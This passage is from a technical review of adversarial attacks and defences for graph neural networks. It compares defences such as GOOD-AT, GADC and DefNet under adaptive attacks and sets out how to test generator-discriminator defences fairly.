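The limit $b_0$ is the budget at which the defended model's accuracy falls to that of the network without edges, because beyond it the defender would do better by discarding the graph. The result is scaled so that perfect accuracy at every budget scores 1 and the network without edges scores 0. For local attacks, the measure uses the whole area under the curve.

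The defences' robustness scores were on average 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under static ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN under global attacks, and most of the others were about as robust as the GCN. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings. On Cora-ML, SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 24% under poisoning with 2.5% of edges changed. Under evasion with 5% of edges changed, it fell to 9%, which is worse than guessing at random among the seven classes.

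Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, later tested the same defences against the global attacks from this study. The table shows the defences' scores on Cora-ML. A GCN that lost no accuracy at any budget would score 0.61.

| Model | Poisoning, attack made for the GCN | Poisoning, attack made for this model | Evasion, attack made for the GCN | Evasion, attack made for this model |
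|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| ProGNN | 0.17 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |
| GNNGuard | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| GRAND | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

All seven defences beat the GCN under static poisoning, and GNNGuard scored twice as high as the GCN. When the attacks were designed for each model, three of the seven fell below the GCN, and GNNGuard's lead over it shrank to 0.04.

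The damage varies widely, however. Without SVD-GCN, the average loss in the table is 29% under poisoning but only 10% under evasion. The 40% average includes SVD-GCN and the local attacks, so it isn't a good estimate for every defence. On the other hand, Li and colleagues trained their own copies of the models, while the attackers computed the edge changes on the originals, so the adaptive columns may make the defences look somewhat better than they are.

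The original study includes one test on a larger graph, the arXiv citation network. In that test, a version of Jaccard-GCN for numerical features partly resisted a static attack but did slightly worse than an undefended GCN under an adaptive attack.

### Reusing the attacked graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a quick unit test for new defences. If any of the graphs removes a defence's advantage, the defence isn't robust in the worst case, and researchers don't need to design a new attack to prove it. The graphs made for ProGNN are especially useful because they also work against many other models.

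Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because the collection may contain no graphs made to attack the defence being tested. Suppose SVD-GCN were new and the collection had no graphs made for it. In the rerun by Li and colleagues, its lowest poisoning score on the other graphs was 0.20, while the GCN's was 0.11. SVD-GCN would have looked nearly twice as robust, although it scored 0.03 under the attack designed for it. Under evasion, the lowest scores were 0.30 for SVD-GCN and 0.32 for the GCN, so the defence would have looked useless, but the test would not have shown that its score can drop to 0.02. Attacks on other models don't reveal SVD-GCN's weakness, and the attack on SVD-GCN is so specialised that it does little damage to other models.

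### What the study left out

Mujkanovic and colleagues did not attack any method based on adversarial training, for three reasons. Adversarial training on a poisoned graph risks reinforcing the attack. An adaptive poisoning attack would also have to differentiate through a training run that itself contains many attacks, which takes a great deal of computation. Finally, it was unclear at the time whether adversarial training on edges worked at all.

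The catalogue of 49 defences covers only work from major conferences and journals. Under robust training, it lists LatGCN, GraphAT and the edge training of Xu and colleagues. It omits DefNet and AN-GCN, and none of its titles refers to a GAN-based defence. The seven failures are therefore not direct evidence about generator-discriminator training, but they show that a good result under Nettack or Mettack proves little.

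### A learned detector for forged edges

A few researchers have run adaptive attacks on their own defences, including SVD-GCN. The inventors' own attack on SVD-GCN did far less damage than the later one, even though it could use fractional edges and the later one couldn't. Such a test is therefore better than no adaptive test, but it may miss serious weaknesses.

Li and colleagues tested their defence, GOOD-AT, in this way. They argue that hand-picked properties such as similarity are easy to get around, a view that *GPromptShield* (2026) repeats. GOOD-AT instead learns to detect edges added by an attack. It trains a GCN on the clean graph and freezes it, then attacks the graph several times with the projected gradient attack of Xu and colleagues. For each attacked graph, it trains a small detector network to distinguish the attack's edges from the original ones, using the features and GCN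 outputs of both endpoints. At test time it deletes every edge that any detector flags, and the GCN classifies the nodes on the remaining graph.

Each detector resembles a GAN's discriminator, but no generator trains against it. Its examples of forged edges come from a real attack with a budget, and its output directly determines which edges the GCN uses. DefNet's discriminator affects predictions only through the encoder.

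Li and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks. The resampling attack runs the usual gradient search, then discards any chosen edge that the detectors flag and draws others until it uses up the budget. The penalty attack adds the detectors' output to its loss, so the search avoids suspicious edges from the start. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora-ML under evasion.

| Edges changed | GCN, ordinary attack | GOOD-AT, ordinary attack | GOOD-AT, resampling | GOOD-AT, penalty |
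|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.26 | 84.25 | 82.59 | 82.94 |
| 9% | 72.15 | 82.71 | 79.38 | 80.54 |
| 15% | 66.39 | 81.61 | 76.54 | 78.63 |

At the largest budget, the better adaptive attack lowers GOOD-AT's accuracy by five points, which is still ten points above the GCN's. But in a separate test of the number of detectors, GOOD-AT reaches only 76.81% under the ordinary attack at the same budget, even with 20 detectors. If that is the right baseline, the adaptive attacks did no extra damage. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

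Edges that escape the detectors also do less harm to an ordinary GCN. Li and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off, because the most damaging edges differ most from genuine ones and are the easiest to detect. They present this general claim as a hypothesis, without a proof. The toy filter shows the same trade-off, since an edge to −0.8 does less damage than one to −1.2.

The resampling attack may exaggerate this trade-off. Its search concentrates on edges that the detectors will reject, so it does little to optimise the edges it falls back on. A stronger attack would exclude flagged edges during the search, as the adapted Nettack did against Jaccard-GCN. This is harder with GOOD-AT, because adding one edge changes the GCN's outputs and can change which other edges the detectors flag. GOOD-AT also can't restore deleted edges. Deletions matter most in local attacks, but the GOOD-AT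 experiments cover only global ones.

The experiments cover more than 25,000 altered graphs, but that number is little evidence of adaptive robustness, because the graphs in the unit test were made to attack other models. GOOD-AT did very well on them, with evasion scores between 0.54 and 0.58. It also did well in an inductive test, where its accuracy on Cora-ML with 10% of edges changed was 76.0%, compared with 59.3% for the GCN. Memorised edges can't explain that result, but the attack was again not adaptive.

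Against poisoning, Li and colleagues use a different defence, in which a network that ignores the edges assigns pseudo-labels to test nodes and the GNN trains on those labels. This works because standard attacks concentrate on the few training nodes. When Mettack changed 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, 99% of its changes involved at least one training node, compared with 19% of genuine edges. The defence scores between 0.45 and 0.47 on the collected graphs, far above the other defences.

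Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can get around the self-training defence by spreading the changes over the whole graph. A version of Mettack that does this was weaker than the standard one against an ordinary GCN, whose accuracy with 20% of edges changed was 66.8% instead of 60.3%. They don't report how the self-training defence performs against the spread-out attack, so the defence's high scores apply only to attackers who don't know about it.

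### Weighting edges by similarity again

Graph adversarial diffusion convolution (GADC) arrives at its defence through a min-max problem. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with generative diffusion models. "Diffusion" here means spreading features along edges, like heat. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution*, a different group from the one behind AN-GCN, look for smoothed features $F$ that solve

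$$\min_F\;\|F-X\|^2+\lambda\max_{L'}\,\operatorname{tr}(F^\top L'F),\qquad \|L'-\tilde L\|\le\varepsilon .$$

The first term keeps $F$ close to the original features $X$. The second penalises differences between linked nodes, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\tilde L$ is a normalised Laplacian. The imagined adversary may replace $\tilde L$ with any matrix $L'$ within distance $\varepsilon$. This adversary makes fractional changes and ignores the classifier's errors, so it is quite unlike a structural attacker. The advantage is that the inner maximum has an exact formula. After an approximation, the solution is to spread features with the matrix

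$$T=\hat A-\varepsilon\,\Phi,$$

where $\Phi_{ij}$ measures the similarity of the features of nodes $i$ and $j$.

The version for structural attacks lets $\varepsilon$ grow without limit and divides $T$ by $-\varepsilon$, which leaves only $\Phi$. Dividing by a negative number reverses the effect, so the defence gives similar neighbours more weight when the derived matrix gives them less. The min-max problem therefore doesn't justify the defence, which simply weights each existing edge by the cosine similarity of its endpoints' features. GNNGuard inspired this version, and the same kind of informed attack should work on it.

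The adaptive test allowed 1,000 edge changes, about a fifth of the edges in Cora, and gave these accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Cora, evasion | Cora, poisoning | Citeseer, evasion | Citeseer, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.71 | 48.99 | 62.78 | 46.98 |
| SVD-GCN | 57.44 | 45.79 | 58.25 | 49.41 |
| GNNGuard | 66.35 | 51.07 | 66.50 | 49.70 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 67.05 | 56.81 | 63.88 | 58.18 |
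| GADC | 72.03 | 70.73 | 72.94 | 68.36 |

GADC leads in every column, by up to 14 points. But the figures come from a single run by its inventors, and their main text doesn't explain how they adapted the attack (Aux-Attack) to each defence. The result for SVD-GCN suggests the attack was weak. SVD-GCN kept 57% accuracy under evasion with 1,000 changes, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues reduced it to 9% with about 250. Since the attack missed such a large weakness in SVD-GCN, it could easily have missed one in GADC.

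### Repairing the graph with a diffusion model

Several recent defences use a diffusion model, a type of generative model best known for producing images, and no discriminator. Training adds noise to real data in many small steps, and the model learns to undo each one. On a graph, the noise consists of random changes to the adjacency matrix. To repair an attacked graph, the defence adds enough noise to obscure the false edges, then uses the learned steps to remove the noise.

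*Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) presents such a method, DiffSP, which leaves the node features unchanged and adds uneven noise to the edges. It is designed to work without assumptions about the dataset or the attack. The method in *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (2025) adds safeguards that keep the repaired graph close to the input graph and use node features to remove remaining false edges. If the feature-based check tends to keep edges between similar nodes, an attacker could exploit it in the same way as Jaccard-GCN's filter.

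Static tests are especially weak evidence for these methods. The repair uses many random steps and yes-or-no decisions about edges, which give an attacker poor gradients. A gradient attack may therefore fail only because the attacker skipped step 4 of the procedure above. A proper test would replace the repair with a smoother approximation while searching for an attack, and average over several random repairs.

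*RGDM* (2026) includes an adaptive test of its defence, which generates additional graph structure with a diffusion model and then trains an existing robust GNN, SG-GSR, on it. In one version of the test, the attacker runs Mettack on the final augmented graph and changes 25% of it. RGDM still improved on SG-GSR alone, by a statistically significant margin on every dataset. But these changes come after the diffusion model has finished, so this version doesn't test whether an attacker could mislead the diffusion model by altering the original graph, as a real attacker would try to do. The paper limits its claim to the tested attacks at this 25% budget.

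Outside tests would be more convincing, but the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues doesn't provide them, because it re-tests gray-box attacks.

### Robustness certificates

Attacks can prove that a defence fails but not that it works, because a better search might succeed where earlier ones failed. A certificate is a proof that no set of changes within a given budget can alter a prediction, even if the attacker knows everything about the model. The true robustness lies between the budget that a certificate covers and the smallest budget at which an attack has succeeded.

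In the toy example without a filter, suppose that no node has a value below −1.2. The most harmful single change lowers the target's average to 0.125, so one change cannot flip the label. Two changes can lower the average to −0.17 and flip the label, so the certified budget is exactly one. In a real GNN there are far too many combinations of changes to check, so certificates rely on bounds that usually understate the model's robustness.

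The certificate that Gosch and colleagues used relies on a majority vote over random variants of the graph. A simpler version shows why the budgets are small. Suppose each variant drops every edge with probability 0.6, and the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes on the clean graph. If an attacker adds $r$ edges, a variant contains none of them with probability $0.6^r$, and it then looks just like a variant of the clean graph. The winning class therefore keeps at least

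$$0.6^{\,r}\,p$$

of the votes. With one false edge and $p=0.95$ this is 0.57, still a majority. With two it is at most 0.36, even if the original vote was unanimous, so the guarantee is gone. Dropping more edges would extend it but leave the model less of the graph to use.

Gosch and colleagues also added random edges to the variants, which allows a tighter calculation. At the rates they used, the previous section's guarantee against three added edges requires about 99% of the votes.

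Three edges are a reasonable budget for an attack on one node in Citeseer, where papers have 3.5 neighbours on average, but very few for a global attack. Five per cent of Citeseer's edges is 183 changes, and a guarantee for a node would have to hold even if the attacker used all of them against it. The proof also applies only to the majority vote, so a defender who runs the network just once, on the graph as received, has no guarantee.

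## What an adaptive test of generator-discriminator defences requires

None of the original papers on DefNet, ContrastNet, AN-GCN and NAGNN reports an adaptive attack on its own model. The study by Mujkanovic and colleagues doesn't report one either, since it cites none of the four papers. One may have been published elsewhere, but the published scores for DefNet, ContrastNet and AN-GCN come from attacks that were static or unclear in design, and those for NAGNN come from unattacked graphs.

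Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes a defence. Most of their experiments take only a few hours on consumer graphics cards, although those on ProGNN and GRAND take several days. The right target for a fair test depends on which parts of the model still run when it makes predictions.

### Defense-GAN

Pouya Samangouei, Maya Kabkab and Rama Chellappa designed Defense-GAN to protect image classifiers. They train a generator $G$ on clean images. When an image $x$ arrives, the defence searches for the noise whose output comes closest to it,

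$$z^*=\arg\min_z\;\|G(z)-x\|^2,$$

and passes $G(z^*)$ to the classifier instead of $x$. The search uses gradient descent from several random starting points. The generator's range is the set of all images it can produce, so this step projects the input onto the range. If an attacker's small pixel changes point away from the range, the projection removes them.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the generator can only produce images with two equal pixels, and the classifier labels an image positive if its first pixel is above zero. The image (0.2, 0.5) projects to (0.35, 0.35), which the classifier labels positive. A static attacker lowers the first pixel to −0.1, which fools the undefended classifier. But (−0.1, 0.5) projects to (0.2, 0.2), so the defended label stays positive. An attacker who knows about the projection lowers both pixels by 0.4. The result, (−0.2, 0.1), projects to (−0.05,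 −0.05), and the label flips. This attack needs a larger change than the static one, so the projection still offers some protection.

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-evaluated Defense-GAN and eight other image defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Mujkanovic and colleagues recount that they could break seven of the nine because these relied on obfuscated gradients. Such defences block or distort the gradients that an attack follows but don't remove the harmful inputs. Defense-GAN's projection has this effect because it consists of many optimisation steps, which are hard to differentiate through. Athalye and colleagues ran the real projection but treated its output as equal to its input when they computed gradients, which is a reasonable approximation because $G(z^*)$ resembles $x$. They also found harmful images within the generator's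 range, which a perfect projection would leave unchanged. Their attack on the complete defence was only partially successful, working on fewer than half of the images.

Wang and colleagues cite both papers in their work on DefNet. They use the re-evaluation to support the claim that training on adversarial examples is the most effective defence, but they don't apply its methods to their own model.

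The Defense-GAN case applies only partly to graph defences. Defense-GAN's generator processes every input, but the generators of DefNet and NAGNN aren't used after training, so an attacker has no projection to get around. AN-GCN does use its generator for predictions, but that generator receives a node's number and some noise, neither of which the attacker has altered. The diffusion models that repair attacked graphs are more similar to Defense-GAN.

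Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that attackers could get past ten methods for detecting altered images. If someone added a discriminator to DefNet to reject suspicious nodes, the system would need a test in which the attacker tries to fool the classifier and the discriminator at the same time.

### DefNet after training

Without its generator and discriminator, DefNet is an ordinary GNN with three layers by default. Its averaging, concatenation and ReLU steps have usable gradients, so an attacker can run a projected gradient attack directly on the trained model. If the underlying GNN is GraphSAGE, random neighbour sampling makes the gradients noisy, so the attack should average them over several samples.

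Even exact gradients can rank edge flips wrongly. Suppose a node has $d$ neighbours with an average value of $a$, and another node has the value $h$. DefNet's mean leaves out the node itself, so adding an edge to the other node changes the average by

$$\frac{h-a}{d+1},\qquad\text{while deleting an edge to a neighbour with value } h \text{ changes it by}\qquad \frac{a-h}{d-1}.$$

The gradient has $d$ in the denominator in both cases, so it overstates the effect of insertions and understates the effect of deletions. Take a node with neighbours at 1 and 0.5, whose average is 0.75. According to the gradient, adding an edge to a node at 0.2 lowers the average by 0.275, and deleting the edge to 1 lowers it by 0.125. The actual decreases are 0.183 and 0.25, so the deletion does more damage. The error is largest at nodes with few neighbours, which are common in citation networks.

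A test should therefore include an attack that tries edge flips directly. The greedy brute-force attack of Mujkanovic and colleagues runs the model once for every possible edge flip at the target or one of its neighbours, makes the most damaging flip, and repeats. It works on any model without adaptation, and it was usually the strongest attack on single nodes in their study. Searching only those edges was enough because their models passed information along only two steps. DefNet has a third layer, so the search must also include edges at the neighbours' neighbours.

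Suppose a target in Cora has six neighbours, and each of these has five others. Cora has 2,810 nodes, so the original search area contains about 20,000 possible flips and the extended one about 104,000. The DefNet experiments set the budget at the target's degree plus two, which is eight flips here, so the extended attack would run the model about 830,000 times for this one node. Each run needs to recompute only a small part of the graph, though, and an attacker could also use gradients to pick a few thousand promising flips and test only those.

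### NAGNN and its extra class

NAGNN's classifier is a GCN or a GAT, so the same gradient and brute-force attacks apply, and two propagation steps are enough for the GCN version. The output for generated nodes remains after training. In their theoretical analysis, Liu and colleagues predict whichever of the $K+1$ classes has the highest score, so a real node can be assigned to the generated class. The tester therefore has to define what counts as a successful attack.

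If the generated class has a score of zero and the correct class is $y$, an attack forces a wrong real class when

$$\max_{c\le K,\;c\ne y}s_c\;>\;\max(s_y,\,0).$$

Suppose an attack leaves a node with a score of −0.2 for the correct class and −0.1 for the only other real class. Both scores are below zero, so the classifier outputs "generated", which might count as a successful detection. If the system then falls back on the highest-scoring real class, the node gets the wrong label. Without the fallback, the attacker must also raise the wrong class's score above zero to force that label. A fair test would run an attack against the system with the fallback and another against the system without it. It would also report how many unattacked nodes the classifier rejects, because a classifier that rejects everything never gives a wrong label.

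Liu and colleagues initialise NAGNN's discriminator with the weights of an already trained GCN or GAT, which makes a good comparison easy to build. A tester could continue training two copies of those weights for the same number of steps, one with generated nodes and one without. If both copies resisted attacks equally well, the generated nodes would have contributed nothing to robustness.

The published baseline isn't such a control, because Liu and colleagues report a weight penalty of 0.005 for NAGNN and 0.0005 for the ordinary GCN. A stronger penalty favours smaller weights, which can make the output less sensitive to changed neighbours even without a GAN. Both copies should use the same penalty.

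The loss on generated nodes also has an adjustable weight, $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 10 and found that clean accuracy was fairly stable up to 1, then dropped quickly at larger values. Repeating the attacks at several values below 1 would show whether giving the generated nodes more weight makes the model more robust.

### Poisoning two networks that train in alternation

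A poisoning attacker has to predict how the altered graph $A'$ will affect training. For an ordinary GNN, this means following one set of weights. In generator-discriminator training, each network's updates depend on the other's:

$$\theta_D^{t+1}=\theta_D^{t}-\eta_D\nabla_{\theta_D}L_D(\theta_D^{t},\theta_G^{t};A'),\qquad
\theta_G^{t+1}=\theta_G^{t}-\eta_G\nabla_{\theta_G}L_G(\theta_D^{t+1},\theta_G^{t};A').$$

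Here $\theta_D$ and $\theta_G$ are the weights of the discriminator and generator, and $\eta_D$ and $\eta_G$ are their step sizes. To compute a meta-gradient, the attacker must differentiate through the whole sequence of updates and store or recompute the intermediate weights. NAGNN makes 30 updates per round. If it converged after ten rounds, each meta-gradient would pass through 300 updates, and an attack with 100 steps would require 30,000 updates in total. On Cora, each discriminator update also processes 1,400 generated nodes.

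Alternating training can also make the meta-gradient misleading. In a simple two-player game, one player adjusts $x$ to lower the product $xy$ and the other adjusts $y$ to raise it. With alternating steps of size 0.1, the pair $(x, y)$ circles (0, 0) and returns to roughly where it started after about 63 rounds. Slightly raising the starting value of $x$ therefore lowers $x$ about 31 rounds later. An attacker who misjudges the length of training could compute a meta-gradient with the wrong sign. Real GANs don't follow this game exactly, but their training can oscillate in a similar way.

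Mujkanovic and colleagues developed Meta-PGD, a strong poisoning attack for ordinary GNNs. It computes meta-gradients as Mettack does but uses them to adjust fractional edge flips, so it can reverse early choices that turn out badly. It often did more damage than Mettack, especially when it started from a poisoned graph that already worked against another model.

Several cheaper tests avoid differentiating through both networks.

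- **Reuse an evasion attack.** The tester attacks the trained classifier, then retrains both networks on the altered graph. This sounds crude, but it did more damage than the poisoning method of Kaidi Xu and colleagues, which alternates between updating the graph and the model's weights.
- **Attack a simplified copy.** NAGNN's generator starts from the average features of the reference node's neighbours. A copy could use that average as the generated node and leave out the generator network, so that only the discriminator's weights change during training. Mujkanovic and colleagues simplified ProGNN in a similar way. They dropped an expensive penalty term from the copies on which they computed the attack, and this didn't weaken it. The final test must still use the complete defence.
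- **Train with several random seeds.** As with ProGNN, the attacker should search on several trained copies. The tester should then measure the damage on copies with new seeds. GAN training adds a second set of starting weights and more random noise, so a single run says little.
- **Transfer graphs made for other models.** The published collection of attacked graphs covers Cora-ML with 2,485 papers, while the NAGNN experiments used a version of Cora with 2,708 and the DefNet experiments one with 2,810. A tester would have to retrain these defences on the collection's own graphs.

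A defence that withstands all of these attacks may still be vulnerable to one designed for it. When Mujkanovic and colleagues transferred global attacks between models, the attack designed for the model under test was the most damaging in 15 of 16 cases.

### Poisoned edges for AN-GCN

A test of AN-GCN should change the edges before training. Liu and colleagues assume a clean training graph, but an attacker could violate that assumption in one of their own examples, a system that looks for faulty cloud components. The edges come from measurements of how the components relate to one another, so someone who manipulates these measurements can alter the graph before AN-GCN learns from it.

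The main technical difficulty is that AN-GCN computes eigenvectors. If an attack changes the Laplacian $L$ by a small amount $\delta L$, the eigenvector $u_i$ changes by approximately

$$\delta u_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{u_j^\top(\delta L)\,u_i}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\,u_j .$$

If two eigenvalues differ by 0.01, the formula multiplies the corresponding term by 100. If they are equal, it divides by zero. Gradients through this step would be very unstable, much like those through SVD-GCN's approximation of the adjacency matrix.

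An attacker could avoid the problem with a surrogate whose spectral weights are a polynomial $p$ of the eigenvalues. The convolution then becomes

$$U\,\mathrm{diag}\big(p(\lambda_1),\dots,p(\lambda_N)\big)\,U^\top=p(L),$$

and the right-hand side needs only sums and products of $L$, with no eigenvectors. Liu and colleagues used such a polynomial filter in their own experiment on how positions affect embeddings. The attacker would run Meta-PGD on this surrogate, and the tester would then train the complete AN-GCN on the resulting graph.

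Both networks must train without the test labels. The tester should also repeat the training after renumbering the nodes at random. If accuracy depends strongly on the numbering, this suggests that the generator is interpolating between nodes with nearby numbers.

### Altered features for AN-GCN

A feature attack after training is much easier to design. An attacker who knows the trained model can compute the exact effect of each feature change, and once the noise is fixed, these effects simply add up. Making the most harmful changes first therefore gives the smallest successful attack on a node.

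Suppose a node's correct class leads its only rival by 0.37, and the four most harmful feature changes lower this lead by 0.20, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.05. The first two changes reduce the lead to 0.02, and the third brings it to −0.06, which flips the label. Three is therefore the exact minimum, so the result also certifies that no two changes would be enough for this node. For a version of Cora with 2,810 papers and 1,433 possible words, the attacker would sort about four million changes for each of the six rival classes, which takes a computer very little time.

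The calculation is exact only for one node and one draw of noise. AN-GCN draws new noise each time, which changes how much every other node contributes to the score. The attacker should therefore average the effects over many draws, and the tester should report how often the attack succeeds on new draws. An attack on all nodes together is harder to optimise, because a feature change that harms one node can help another. The tester should also run a feature attack with the same budget on a GCN.

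### Controls for a convincing study

For every edge attack, the evaluation should compare the defence with a neural network that ignores the edges, to show when the defender would do better without the graph. For feature attacks, it should compare the defence with a classifier that uses the edges and known labels but ignores the features.

The test should also compare each defence with a version of the same model without the GAN. For DefNet, this is the missing version that keeps contrastive training on attacked embeddings but has no generator. For NAGNN, it is the copy that continues training without generated nodes. For AN-GCN, it is a spectral classifier that stores the eigenvectors of the same poisoned training graph. All versions should get equal access to labels and equal tuning effort.

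The attacker's budget should increase until accuracy collapses. DefNet's published encoder uses a node's own features only through its neighbours, so an attacker with an unlimited budget controls almost everything that determines the prediction. Accuracy should then approach zero, and a plateau at 60% would suggest a failed search rather than a strong defence. This check doesn't apply to edge changes made after AN-GCN is trained. At each budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues keep the result of the strongest attack they have found, including attacks with smaller budgets, so the accuracy curve can't rise just because one search went badly.

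Random attacks also help check the gradients. The tester draws many random sets of edge changes within the budget and keeps the most harmful set. If it does more damage than the gradient attack, the gradients are probably misleading. Athalye and colleagues treat both this result and the failure of attacks with an unlimited budget as signs of obfuscated gradients in image defences. In the DefNet experiments on PolBlogs, random edges did more damage than the gradient attack. A tester who sees the same pattern on a defended model should fix the attack before reporting a robustness score.
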